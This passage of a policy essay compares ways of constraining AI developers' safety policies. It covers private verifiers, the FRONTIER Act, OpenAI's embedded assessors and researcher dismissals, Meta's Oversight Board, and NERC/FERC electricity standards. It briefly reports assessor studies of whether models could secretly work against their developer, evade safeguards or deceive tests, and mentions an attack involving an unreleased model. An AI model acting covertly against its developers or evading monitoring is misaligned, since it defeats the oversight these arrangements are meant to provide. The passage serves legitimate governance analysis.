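Under most of these proposals, the developer selects and pays its verifier. The Institute for Law & AI objects that this rewards verifiers for being lenient, and experiments with auditors in other industries support this concern. If a verifier refuses to certify a new policy because it drops a test, the developer can look for another verifier that will. The strict verifier then loses a client that may account for much of its income, since only a handful of developers are large enough to need the service.

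Supporters of private verification can answer that a verifier also risks losing its license. That threat works best when the government can tell good work from bad, which is difficult if the harm is a rare catastrophe. A lenient verifier might certify weak policies for years before anything went wrong.

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the organization assessing the risk would lose its own money if it judged badly. An insurer could raise the premium when a company loosened a rule, which would make the company pay for the added risk in advance. This is attractive for moderate accidents but less convincing for the worst ones. An insurer cannot lose more than it has, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that bankrupts it from one ten times larger. Insurers would also have very little history on which to base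 premiums.

#### Whether a verifier could override a loosened policy

A verifier that judges whether a company's policy is adequate can reject it, but one that only checks compliance has to accept whatever the company has adopted. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, would use both methods.

The opinion newsletter amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, summarizes how the bill divides companies. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits of whether they followed it. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework, followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including when the company uses its models internally. Very large developers are those with more than $5 billion in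 revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, almost certainly including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The adequacy test would set a minimum, so it would do more to improve weak policies than to preserve strong ones. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, suppose the verifier considers a strictness of 5 adequate. A company at 8 could loosen its policy to 5 and still pass, whereas an outside body with a veto could keep the policy at 8. But if a company starts at 2, a veto would not make its policy stricter, while the verifier could insist on 5.

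Under the bill, verifiers would report to federal overseers, and the government could impose emergency restrictions if catastrophic risk were imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before that point. Unless Congress adds them, a verifier might declare a loosened policy inadequate while the company continues to use it.

### The White House accord and the September pledge

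On September 12, 2026, before any law required outside scrutiny, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host independent evaluators with the kind of access its employees have, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This access was meant to let outsiders see how a company uses and monitors its models day to day, since most earlier evaluators had tested models from outside, shortly before release.

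On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Its reported terms do not give the auditor a say in the content of a company's safety policy.

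OpenAI said the assessments under its later agreements with outside researchers support its commitments in the accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which had promised more. The accord requires independent assessments of safety controls, but a company can meet this requirement without giving the assessors anything like an employee's access.

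### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their assignments differ considerably.

Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which builds tools for examining models' inner workings, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

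These arrangements should allow deeper work than the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, because a team that stays for months can check more of the evidence itself. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI for that investigation, and six in total after two more visits. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

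#### Access and contact with staff

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning they produce before answering) and a large number of records from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

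OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, which removes the most obvious incentive to please OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce still has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it needs the company's agreement for the broader assessment they both intend to carry out in early 2027.

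Apollo is less free to talk with OpenAI's employees than an employee would be. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. If another employee approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI would therefore learn of the contact even if the employee wanted to raise a problem in confidence.

#### Redaction and publication

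Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

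Suppose an employee told an assessor that OpenAI planned to drop the requirement to halt development at the Critical level. Under these rules, the assessor could not warn the public based on that conversation. It could ask OpenAI to confirm the plan, and if OpenAI refused, it could report that the company had declined to confirm something relevant to the assessor's work.

Transluce controls the content of its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models involved in the Hugging Face attack included an unreleased one, so the restriction covers a kind of model that has already caused serious harm. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redaction to that committee.

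The assessors come closest to influencing OpenAI's policy through this route to the committee. The committee can stop a release, and evidence that OpenAI's tests miss deceptive behavior might persuade it to demand stricter tests. But the assessors cannot propose an amendment that OpenAI must consider, and the announced terms do not require the company to consult them before it changes the framework.

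Anthropic made the original pledge, but its program is harder to assess because the company does not appear to have published terms as detailed as Apollo's or Transluce's by the end of November. Without such terms, outsiders cannot tell whether its assessors would have freer contact with staff or more say over publication.

#### How far the agreements fall short of the pledge

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider has failed to ask about.

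The assessments' narrow subjects matter as much as the assessors' restricted access. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreement over its scope. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assignments involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will mostly examine whether OpenAI is right about how its models behave, rather than its compliance with the framework or changes to it.

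GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disagreements. It says they should cover the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the security controls and permissions placed on those agents, and model alignment. By this standard, OpenAI's agreements cover alignment well and monitoring in part, but none of the assignments focuses on security controls and permissions. The two assignments with a published length last six weeks and four months. At least one agreement provides a way to escalate disputes.

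Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what the investigators see. The criticism is persuasive, although a company does need some control because it must secure its model weights and screen visitors. Neither reason explains why an assessor who has passed the screening should be unable to speak privately with an engineer.

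OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The follow-up with Transluce would support this defense if it goes ahead as planned. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

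That would be real progress, and no law required OpenAI to offer it. But Altman promised employee-like access in September, when the same security concerns were already obvious. OpenAI seems to have begun a worthwhile pilot but not yet done what he promised.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

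According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He noted that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason. Balesni wrote that the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

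The three fired researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors and warned that their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

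OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said they were finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

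Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public evidence. The company has not described the breach, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Both accounts could also be true, because someone could break a confidentiality policy by sharing information with an outside evaluator to make the evaluation work. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI's later agreement with METR is evidence against that, but the agreement's limited scope suggests he was partly right.

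Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees cautious. An assessor who wants to know why OpenAI loosened a rule depends on staff to explain which tests the old rule required and what the results were. An employee who has seen a colleague lose his job after working with METR may answer only the question asked. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to government authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but a private assessor is neither. A contract could help by stating what employees may share and requiring someone other than their managers to judge alleged breaches.

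### Amodei's proposals and the bills in Congress

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development, with five principles for legislation. According to Mathur, developers would have to assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally, and outsiders would test the models and audit the companies. Evaluators working inside each company would have much the same access as its staff. The law would also control the overall pace of development and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

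Two of his ideas would limit what companies can change by themselves. The law would forbid a developer to train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Regulators could also block a release, or even training and internal use, if they considered the risk unacceptable. If a company deleted a similar threshold from its own policy, the legal one would still apply. The company could still weaken any of its rules that went beyond the law.

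To limit recursive self-improvement, Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to develop its successors. Anthropic's current 14-day wait is voluntary, but if Congress set the longer period by statute, Anthropic would have to persuade legislators, or a regulator they had authorized, to shorten it.

None of the five principles would give outsiders a vote on changes to a company's policy. The evaluators would assess whether a company's safety practices are adequate, which is broader than the assignments at OpenAI. Regulators would decide whether a model could proceed. Making that decision may be a better use of public authority than reviewing every policy edit, since a regulator that can stop a dangerous model has less need to control how the company describes its safeguards. But the regulator would need enough expertise to use that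 power before the model caused harm.

Some legislators want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under such a ban, a company could not authorize a prohibited system by changing its policy. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a full pause or ban, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

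The FRONTIER Act is the most relevant of the bills to policy changes because of its test of adequacy. It was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee as of September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a floor vote in December. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs House work on AI, prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models, so supporters of outside scrutiny disagree about who should carry it out.

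OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes a federal law based on the approach of three state laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup* describes the blueprint as "reverse federalism". If Congress copied only those laws, developers across the country would have to disclose changes to their safety policies but would still decide on them alone.

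A federal law could also weaken the existing duties. Trahan's office told Saxena that the proposed legislation would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A national test of adequacy could protect the public better than a state duty to publish reasons. But if Congress displaced the state laws and set no rule of its own on amendments, a developer could loosen its policy without having to explain the change publicly, as long as its verifier still considered the policy adequate.

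## Meta's Oversight Board: binding on cases, advisory on policy

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove or restore a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, but it can only advise Meta on its rules about what people may post. Meta must respond to that advice. Meta created the Board in 2019, and it now has 21 members. The Board has more authority over individual decisions than the outside assessors at OpenAI.

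### Rulings and recommendations

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a decision about a post, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and a five-member panel usually decides each one. Bylaws published by the Oversight Board (2025) require Meta to carry out a ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity.

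When the panel rules on a case, it can also make recommendations about the underlying rule. Meta has to consider them and respond publicly within 60 days, but it may reject them.

| Subject | What the Board can do | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| One post | Decide | Comply within seven days |
| Identical posts | Nothing further | Apply the ruling if feasible |
| A rule involved in a case | Recommend a change | Respond within 60 days |
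| A rule on which Meta requests advice | Publish an opinion | Respond within 60 days |
| A rule change that Meta does not refer | Comment, or wait for a case | Nothing until the Board makes a recommendation |

Two cases from September 2026 illustrate the difference. One concerned an AI-generated video in which a Scottish politician appeared to excuse rape by refugees, and the other a manipulated interview that ridiculed a volunteer who promoted menstrual health education. The Board ruled that Meta should have taken down the first video, and Meta removed the second after the Board got involved. The Board also considered Meta's rules on AI-generated content "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", and Meta had not agreed to many of its earlier recommendations on labeling such content, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally*.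 The Board could not force Meta to adopt those recommendations.

### An opinion that changed a rule

Only Meta can request a policy advisory opinion, which concerns a rule and need not involve a case. The Board may decline. If it accepts, it questions Meta, consults experts, invites public comments and then publishes its opinion. All such opinions are advisory under the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023).

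The Board's opinion on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", led Meta to change a rule. Meta had been removing posts that used the word for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, whatever the writer meant by it. The company began reviewing the rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a replacement, and in 2023 it asked the Board for an opinion. In March 2024 the Board called the blanket ban disproportionate because it removed news reports and academic discussion along with praise for terrorists. It recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a signal of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would follow this approach.

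The Board had in effect settled a deadlock inside Meta, though Meta was free to reject the answer. Meta had asked for advice because it already doubted its own rule. A company is much less likely to ask when its management has made up its mind.

### January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking program, in which partner organizations reviewed posts for accuracy, and introduce Community Notes, which users write. Meta also rewrote its rules on hateful conduct, for example to allow users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta did not consult the Board beforehand, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. Neither the charter nor the bylaws required it to.

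In April 2025 the Board published its first rulings on posts since the change. It criticized Meta for announcing the new rules hastily and outside its normal procedure, and called on the company to assess their effects on human rights. The criticism divided opinion in the United States. According to Improve the News' *Meta's Oversight Board Voices Concern Over Content Policy Changes*, one side welcomed a needed check, while the other saw an "Orwellian" body that wanted to stop Meta's change of course. Any outside body with power over rules faces this difficulty, because people who dislike the outcome will question its democratic legitimacy.

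The Board could still rule on individual posts. In April it overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts supporting the 2024 anti-immigrant riots in Britain, while a majority agreed with Meta that two videos about transgender people could stay up. But under the charter the Board judges Meta's decisions against Meta's own policies and values, so when Meta rewrites a policy, it changes much of the standard the Board applies.

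The Board can also appeal to human rights. Its charter requires members to pay particular attention to how *removing* content affects free expression, which gives the Board a firmer basis for objecting to a strict rule, like the one on "shaheed", than to a permissive one.

The Board had even less power over fact-checking. The bylaws mention appeals against fact-checkers' ratings only as a future possibility, so the Board had no case through which it could rule on the end of the program. If policy changes had required its approval, the Board could have kept the old hateful conduct rules in force until Meta persuaded it to accept the new ones. Even if Meta had only been required to consult it, the Board would have raised its objections before the new rules took effect, instead of more than three months later.

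### The opinion on Community Notes

Meta did ask the Board for advice on expanding Community Notes outside the United States. Under this system, an algorithm publishes a user's note when enough people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. The Board accepted the request in November 2025 and received 23 public comments.

Meta asked the Board only which features of a country should count against introducing Community Notes there and how to weigh them. It did not ask whether notes should replace fact-checkers, so the Board made no independent recommendation on that, although many of the public comments opposed it. Romer and Rosenthal's point about proposers also applies to whoever writes the question, because the question limits the answer. Meta also gave the Board only high-level figures, in confidence, on how the notes had performed in the United States. The Oversight Board's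 *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, acknowledges that the Board could not analyze the program's successes or failures from such data.

Within those limits, the Board's advice was fairly strict. It recommended leaving out of the expansion any country that was in crisis or protracted conflict, had a history of large disinformation networks, or had persistent obstacles to internet access. It also advised Meta to hold off in repressive countries with weak civil societies until it could demonstrate that it protected the identities of people who wrote notes. To check this, the Board asked Meta to hand over its criteria every six months during the initial expansion, with evidence of how it had applied them to each country.

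Meta classified its response as "implementing in part". In its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta wrote that it intended to update the Board on any criteria it considered, which "may include a risk matrix", and to discuss the format of its reports. The Board had asked for something it could verify, but Meta did not commit to the six-month schedule or to evidence for each country.

On September 9, 2026, Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, Meta hoped the notes would eventually end the need for its fact-checking program there but gave no date. The Oversight Board (2026) replied the next day that its risk factors "certainly exist" in some of these countries and that it had not received the first report on Meta's criteria.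 It also urged Meta not to treat the notes as a substitute for fact-checking, which the notes often rely on.

In Meta's defense, the Board had recommended testing first and thanked the company for doing so. OhMyGeek!'s *Las «Notas de la Comunidad» llegan a Latinoamérica en Instagram y Facebook* (2026) reports that users cannot see the notes during the first stage and that fact-checking continues for now. Meta could also argue that a test is not yet an expansion, so no report is due. A commentary in Just Security takes the opinion as evidence that the Board can meaningfully check a platform's power. That may prove right if Meta keeps the notes out of the riskiest countries. If Meta launches them there anyway, the Board can publish another statement, but its policy advice is not binding.

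### How many recommendations Meta follows

Meta and the Board both count how often the company follows recommendations, and they arrive at different figures.

| Who counts | Recommendations | Share | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board, 2024 annual report | 317 | 74% | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does |
| Board, website in September 2026 | Over 250 | 60% | Implemented or in progress |
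| Meta, to the end of 2025 | 326 | 80% | Meta has committed to implement them or explore whether it can |

The first figure comes from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, the second from the Board's homepage (2024), and the third from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. The homepage count is undated and may be old.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) uses a stricter measure, sorting recommendations by what Meta has published to prove its claims. By that measure, Meta had fully implemented 60 of the 317 recommendations and partly implemented 47, together about a third. It had reported progress on another 89. Meta said it had already done, or was already doing, what a further 47 called for, but it had published nothing to demonstrate this. It had declined 34 outright and 12 more after studying whether they were feasible.

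Those 12 show a weakness in Meta's 80% figure. Meta can promise to explore whether a recommendation is feasible and then refuse it, as it did when the Oversight Board asked for a public list, or at least examples, of the people and organizations Meta designates as dangerous. Meta also decides when to close a recommendation in its own records. In its appendix for the second half of 2025, it considered a recommendation on reporting restrictions "complete" because of the reports it already publishes.

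These percentages don't account for how much each recommendation matters. Meta's own account, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), credits the Board with better notices to users whose posts Meta removes after a government reports them as illegal. Over a year, the share of users notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. This reform is useful but requires little of Meta. On elections, by contrast, IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Board was still asking for public measures of Meta's performance that it had first requested after Brazil's 2022 vote. Counting each of these as one recommendation overstates the Board's influence.

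The Board still has considerable influence on policy for a body that cannot compel policy changes. About a hundred documented changes in four years is more than any outsider can show for an AI developer's safety policy, though most were changes that Meta was willing to make.

### The trust, the members and the charter

Meta pays for the Board through a trust and cannot take back what it has contributed, so it cannot cut off current funding after a ruling it dislikes. The company put in $130 million at the start, meant to last six years, according to Lawfare, and added $150 million in 2022. But Meta remains the only contributor, and under the bylaws it uses the trust's annual reports to decide on future funding. This gives members some reason to consider how their rulings might affect the next grant.

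According to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the trust would oversee the Board's process and administration, and the Board would have its own staff. Meta selects three to six individual trustees and one corporate trustee. The individual trustees may not interfere in rulings, but they confirm new Board members and help approve the budget.

Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them. The Board now finds its own candidates and votes on each. The individual trustees, as managers of the company that runs the Board, then appoint or reject them within 30 days. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The managers can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a content decision.

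Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees, so Meta cannot abolish the Board's power over posts by itself. The right of Anthropic's trust to approve certain Risk Reports has no such protection.

The bylaws are easier to amend. Meta may amend the article that sets out its own duties after consulting the Board, if the individual managers consent. If the amendment would take away an authority of the Board, two thirds of the Board's members must also agree. It is unclear whether the two-thirds requirement would apply to extending the 60-day deadline for responses, because that deadline is a duty of Meta's rather than an authority of the Board's.

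These protections cover the Board itself but not Meta's content rules, so the company was able to rewrite its hateful conduct policy in January 2025 without amending the charter. Meta can also leave the arrangement slowly by declining to renew the Board's funding.

### The proposal to copy the Board

In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos argued that AI companies should set up bodies of this kind before a disaster forces them to. They wrote that legislation is necessary but slow, and that companies move on to new technology before legislators have dealt with the previous generation. They argued that an oversight body could respond faster, and that it should control its own membership and have a remit that can adapt to new problems. They admit that content moderation differs from AI governance but think both raise the same underlying problem of how to constrain private power over the public.

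Both authors are paid members of the Board, so they have an interest in the argument. The Board says on its website that it is keen to share its experience with other companies, and Turner writes that it is increasingly placed to serve the whole technology sector. These interests are a reason to check the evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong. Yoshino and Lemos write that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part", by the Board's count. The Board's similar figure of 74% also included work in progress and work that Meta said it was already doing. Documented adoption, in whole or in part, was less than half of that figure.

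A larger problem is which standard such a body would apply. Yoshino and Lemos look for a standard that a company cannot change for convenience, and they suggest two: rules the company has committed to in advance, such as Meta's community standards, and international human rights law. But Meta changed its community standards in January 2025 without asking anyone on the Board. International human rights law is beyond a company's control and has a lot to offer on censorship or surveillance, but it does not specify how often to test a model for bioweapons capabilities or how much evidence a company should have before a release.

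An AI developer that copied the Board exactly would make its oversight body's decisions binding on individual cases but its policy recommendations only advisory. The developer could therefore loosen its safety policy over the body's objections, as long as it published a reply.

Binding power over individual cases would matter much more in AI, however, because a ruling on whether to release a model affects everyone who would use it or be harmed by its misuse, while a ruling on a Facebook post affects that post and perhaps some copies. The power to block releases would also give an outside body some influence over the developer's safety policy, as it does for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

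An oversight body for AI developers would need a different procedure. The Board may take up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90, which is far too long for a product launch, though it completes expedited reviews within 30 days. Meta can also act as it sees fit while an expedited case is pending. That is tolerable for a post, which Meta can take down later, but a developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, so the body would have to rule before the release.

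A founding member of the Board makes a similar point in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, arguing that a body that only reacts to cases after harm has occurred is too slow for AI. The article calls for a mandate to anticipate risks and for an industry-wide fund, so that no overseer depends on a single company. It also proposes letting the Board present its annual report directly to Meta's directors. These changes would give an overseer more freedom to choose its subjects and a more secure income, but they would not require a company to submit policy changes to it.

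Such a requirement would be a modest addition. A developer could promise in the oversight body's charter to refer every material change to its safety policy and to wait for a published opinion, perhaps for 30 days, before applying any part that loosened the rules. It could still ignore the advice, but it could not refer only the changes it wanted help with, and it would need the overseers' consent to drop the promise.

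## US electricity and securities rules: industry drafts, an agency reviews

In the US electricity and securities industries, private bodies draft binding rules, but most changes need a federal agency's approval. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews the standards that keep the power grid reliable, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the rules of stock exchanges. FERC can reject a standard or order a new one but cannot write one, whereas the SEC can amend an exchange's rules itself.

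### How an electricity standard becomes binding

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes mandatory standards for the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid. One standard governs how utilities protect critical substations from physical attack. A Standards Committee manages the drafting. NERC's voters are divided into ten segments, and each segment elects two of the committee's members, according to NERC's *Nominations and Elections*. A team of experts writes a draft, NERC publishes it for comment, usually for 45 days, and the segments vote on it.

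Six segments represent the industry: transmission owners, grid operators, utilities that supply customers, utilities that depend on others' transmission lines, generators, and electricity marketers. Two more represent large and small consumers. The last two represent government bodies and the regional organizations that help NERC enforce its standards.

A standard passes if at least 75% of the ballot pool returns a ballot and at least two thirds of the weighted vote is in favor. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) gives each of the ten segments equal weight so that no two interests can dominate the process and no single one can defeat a standard. If three segments unanimously oppose a draft and the other seven unanimously support it, it passes with 70%. If a fourth segment also opposed it, the draft would get 60% and fail.

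NERC calculates each segment's share of yes votes, ignoring abstentions, and averages the shares:

weighted vote = sum of [yes / (yes + no)] for each segment ÷ number of segments that voted

Segments with fewer than ten votes count for proportionally less. In a hypothetical ballot from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), transmission owners cast 200 votes for a standard and 40 against, which adds 0.833 to the sum. Generators cast 7 for and 10 against, which adds 0.412. The eight segments total 5.491, so the weighted vote is 68.6% and the standard narrowly passes. Without weighting, it would have received 74.9%.

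Weighting gives small segments a lot of influence. The grid operators cast only ten votes in this example, but the standard would have failed if two of them had switched from yes to no. Among transmission owners, 38 would have had to switch. Nobody in either consumer segment voted for or against the standard, so the example has only eight segments, and equal weighting gave consumers no influence on the result.

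If a standard passes, NERC's board of trustees decides whether to adopt it and send it to FERC. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act allows FERC to approve a standard that is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. If FERC disapproves a standard, it must send it back to NERC for further work. FERC may also order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter.

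The procedure worked smoothly for a recent cybersecurity standard. In June 2025, FERC approved a standard on monitoring utilities' internal networks but ordered NERC to extend it to systems that control access to those networks. NERC asked what the order covered, and FERC answered within four weeks. The revised standard passed its final ballot in March 2026 with 87.33% approval, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), about six months before FERC's deadline.

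### When the ballot fails

Before NERC adopted section 321 of its rules, the industry could vote down a standard that FERC had ordered. NERC (2010) reported that just over a third of a ballot pool could reject such a standard, and that this had happened. The rejected draft would reach neither NERC's board nor FERC. According to FERC, the board could then only let the process start again with a new request.

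NERC's board approved a version of section 321 in June 2010, but NERC delayed filing it at the request of senior FERC staff, according to *ROP Section 300 Alternatives A and B*. The current rule applies when FERC or another government authority has ordered NERC to address a specific matter and the ballot pool has failed to approve a standard that adequately addresses it. The board may then send the draft back to the Standards Committee, which holds a public technical conference, writes a memorandum on the alternatives and puts the draft to one more ballot. If the draft gets two thirds of the vote, it passes as usual. If it gets less than that but at least 60%, the board may still adopt it after inviting further comments.

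The board can also bypass the voters by having the Standards Committee draft a standard, publishing the draft for comment and adopting it without another ballot. If the committee doesn't produce a draft, NERC's management can write one. Section 321 also covers a standard that passes its ballot but doesn't satisfy FERC's order. The board can return such a standard to the committee with instructions, according to NERC's chart of the procedure.

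These powers depend on an order from a government authority, and without one, a revision can take years. After a rise in reported attacks on substations, FERC asked NERC in December 2022 to evaluate its physical security standard but did not order a revision. NERC's first draft of a stricter version received 11.67% approval in a July 2024 ballot. Later drafts received 47.37%, 57.27% and, in May 2026, 79.21%. NERC filed the standard with FERC in July 2026, two years after the first ballot (Coyne 2026, *Standards Update*).

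The rising vote may mean that the draft improved or that it became easier on the industry. Some companies wanted companies with no critical substations to reassess their risks every 60 months, but the drafters kept the interval at 36. The drafters left companies some freedom to choose and justify the kind of electrical fault assumed in their assessments. NERC has also proposed a section 322, which would let its board issue a directive when the board sees too little progress on an urgent risk.

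### Solar, wind and battery plants in 2024

NERC's board first used section 321 in August 2024. Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that react within milliseconds. When the grid's voltage or frequency was disturbed, some of these plants cut their output or disconnected, which could make the disturbance worse. In October 2023 FERC ordered NERC to submit standards by November 4, 2024 that would require such plants to "ride through" disturbances by staying connected and continuing to operate.

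FERC specified much of the standard's content, though it did not write the standard. Plants had to keep supplying current during disturbances within a defined range. NERC could exempt only existing plants that could not comply without replacing equipment. According to FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), the industry had known since at least 2016 that the problem needed to be addressed.

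NERC shortened the usual comment and ballot periods to meet the deadline. NERC (2024) warned voters that the period ending on August 12 would be the last chance for an ordinary ballot, and that the board might act afterward. The draft, PRC-029-1, failed its third ballot. On August 15 the board invoked section 321. *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (NERC, 2024) describes the decision as a response to a critical and rapidly growing risk.

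The Standards Committee and NERC held a two-day conference in Washington in early September. NERC had considered requirements stricter than those in an existing voluntary engineering standard but dropped them because of industry comments at the conference. The revised draft appears to have passed the additional ballot. NERC's board approved it on October 8, according to Stradford (2024), and NERC filed it on the last day allowed.

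| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of FERC's order | October 30, 2023 | |
| End of last ordinary ballot | August 12, 2024 | 287 |
| Board invokes section 321 | August 15, 2024 | 3 |
| Technical conference begins | September 4, 2024 | 20 |
| Board approves the standard | October 8, 2024 | 34 |
| NERC files it with FERC | November 4, 2024 | 27 |
| FERC proposes to approve it | December 19, 2024 | 45 |
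| Publication of FERC's approval | July 29, 2025 | 222 |
| Enforcement begins | October 1, 2026 | 429 |

The board approved the standard only 57 days after the failed ballot ended. FERC then took almost nine months to review it, and plant owners had another 14 months before enforcement began. The weaker rules stayed in force throughout. Section 321 removed the ballot obstacle but did little to shorten the rest of the delay.

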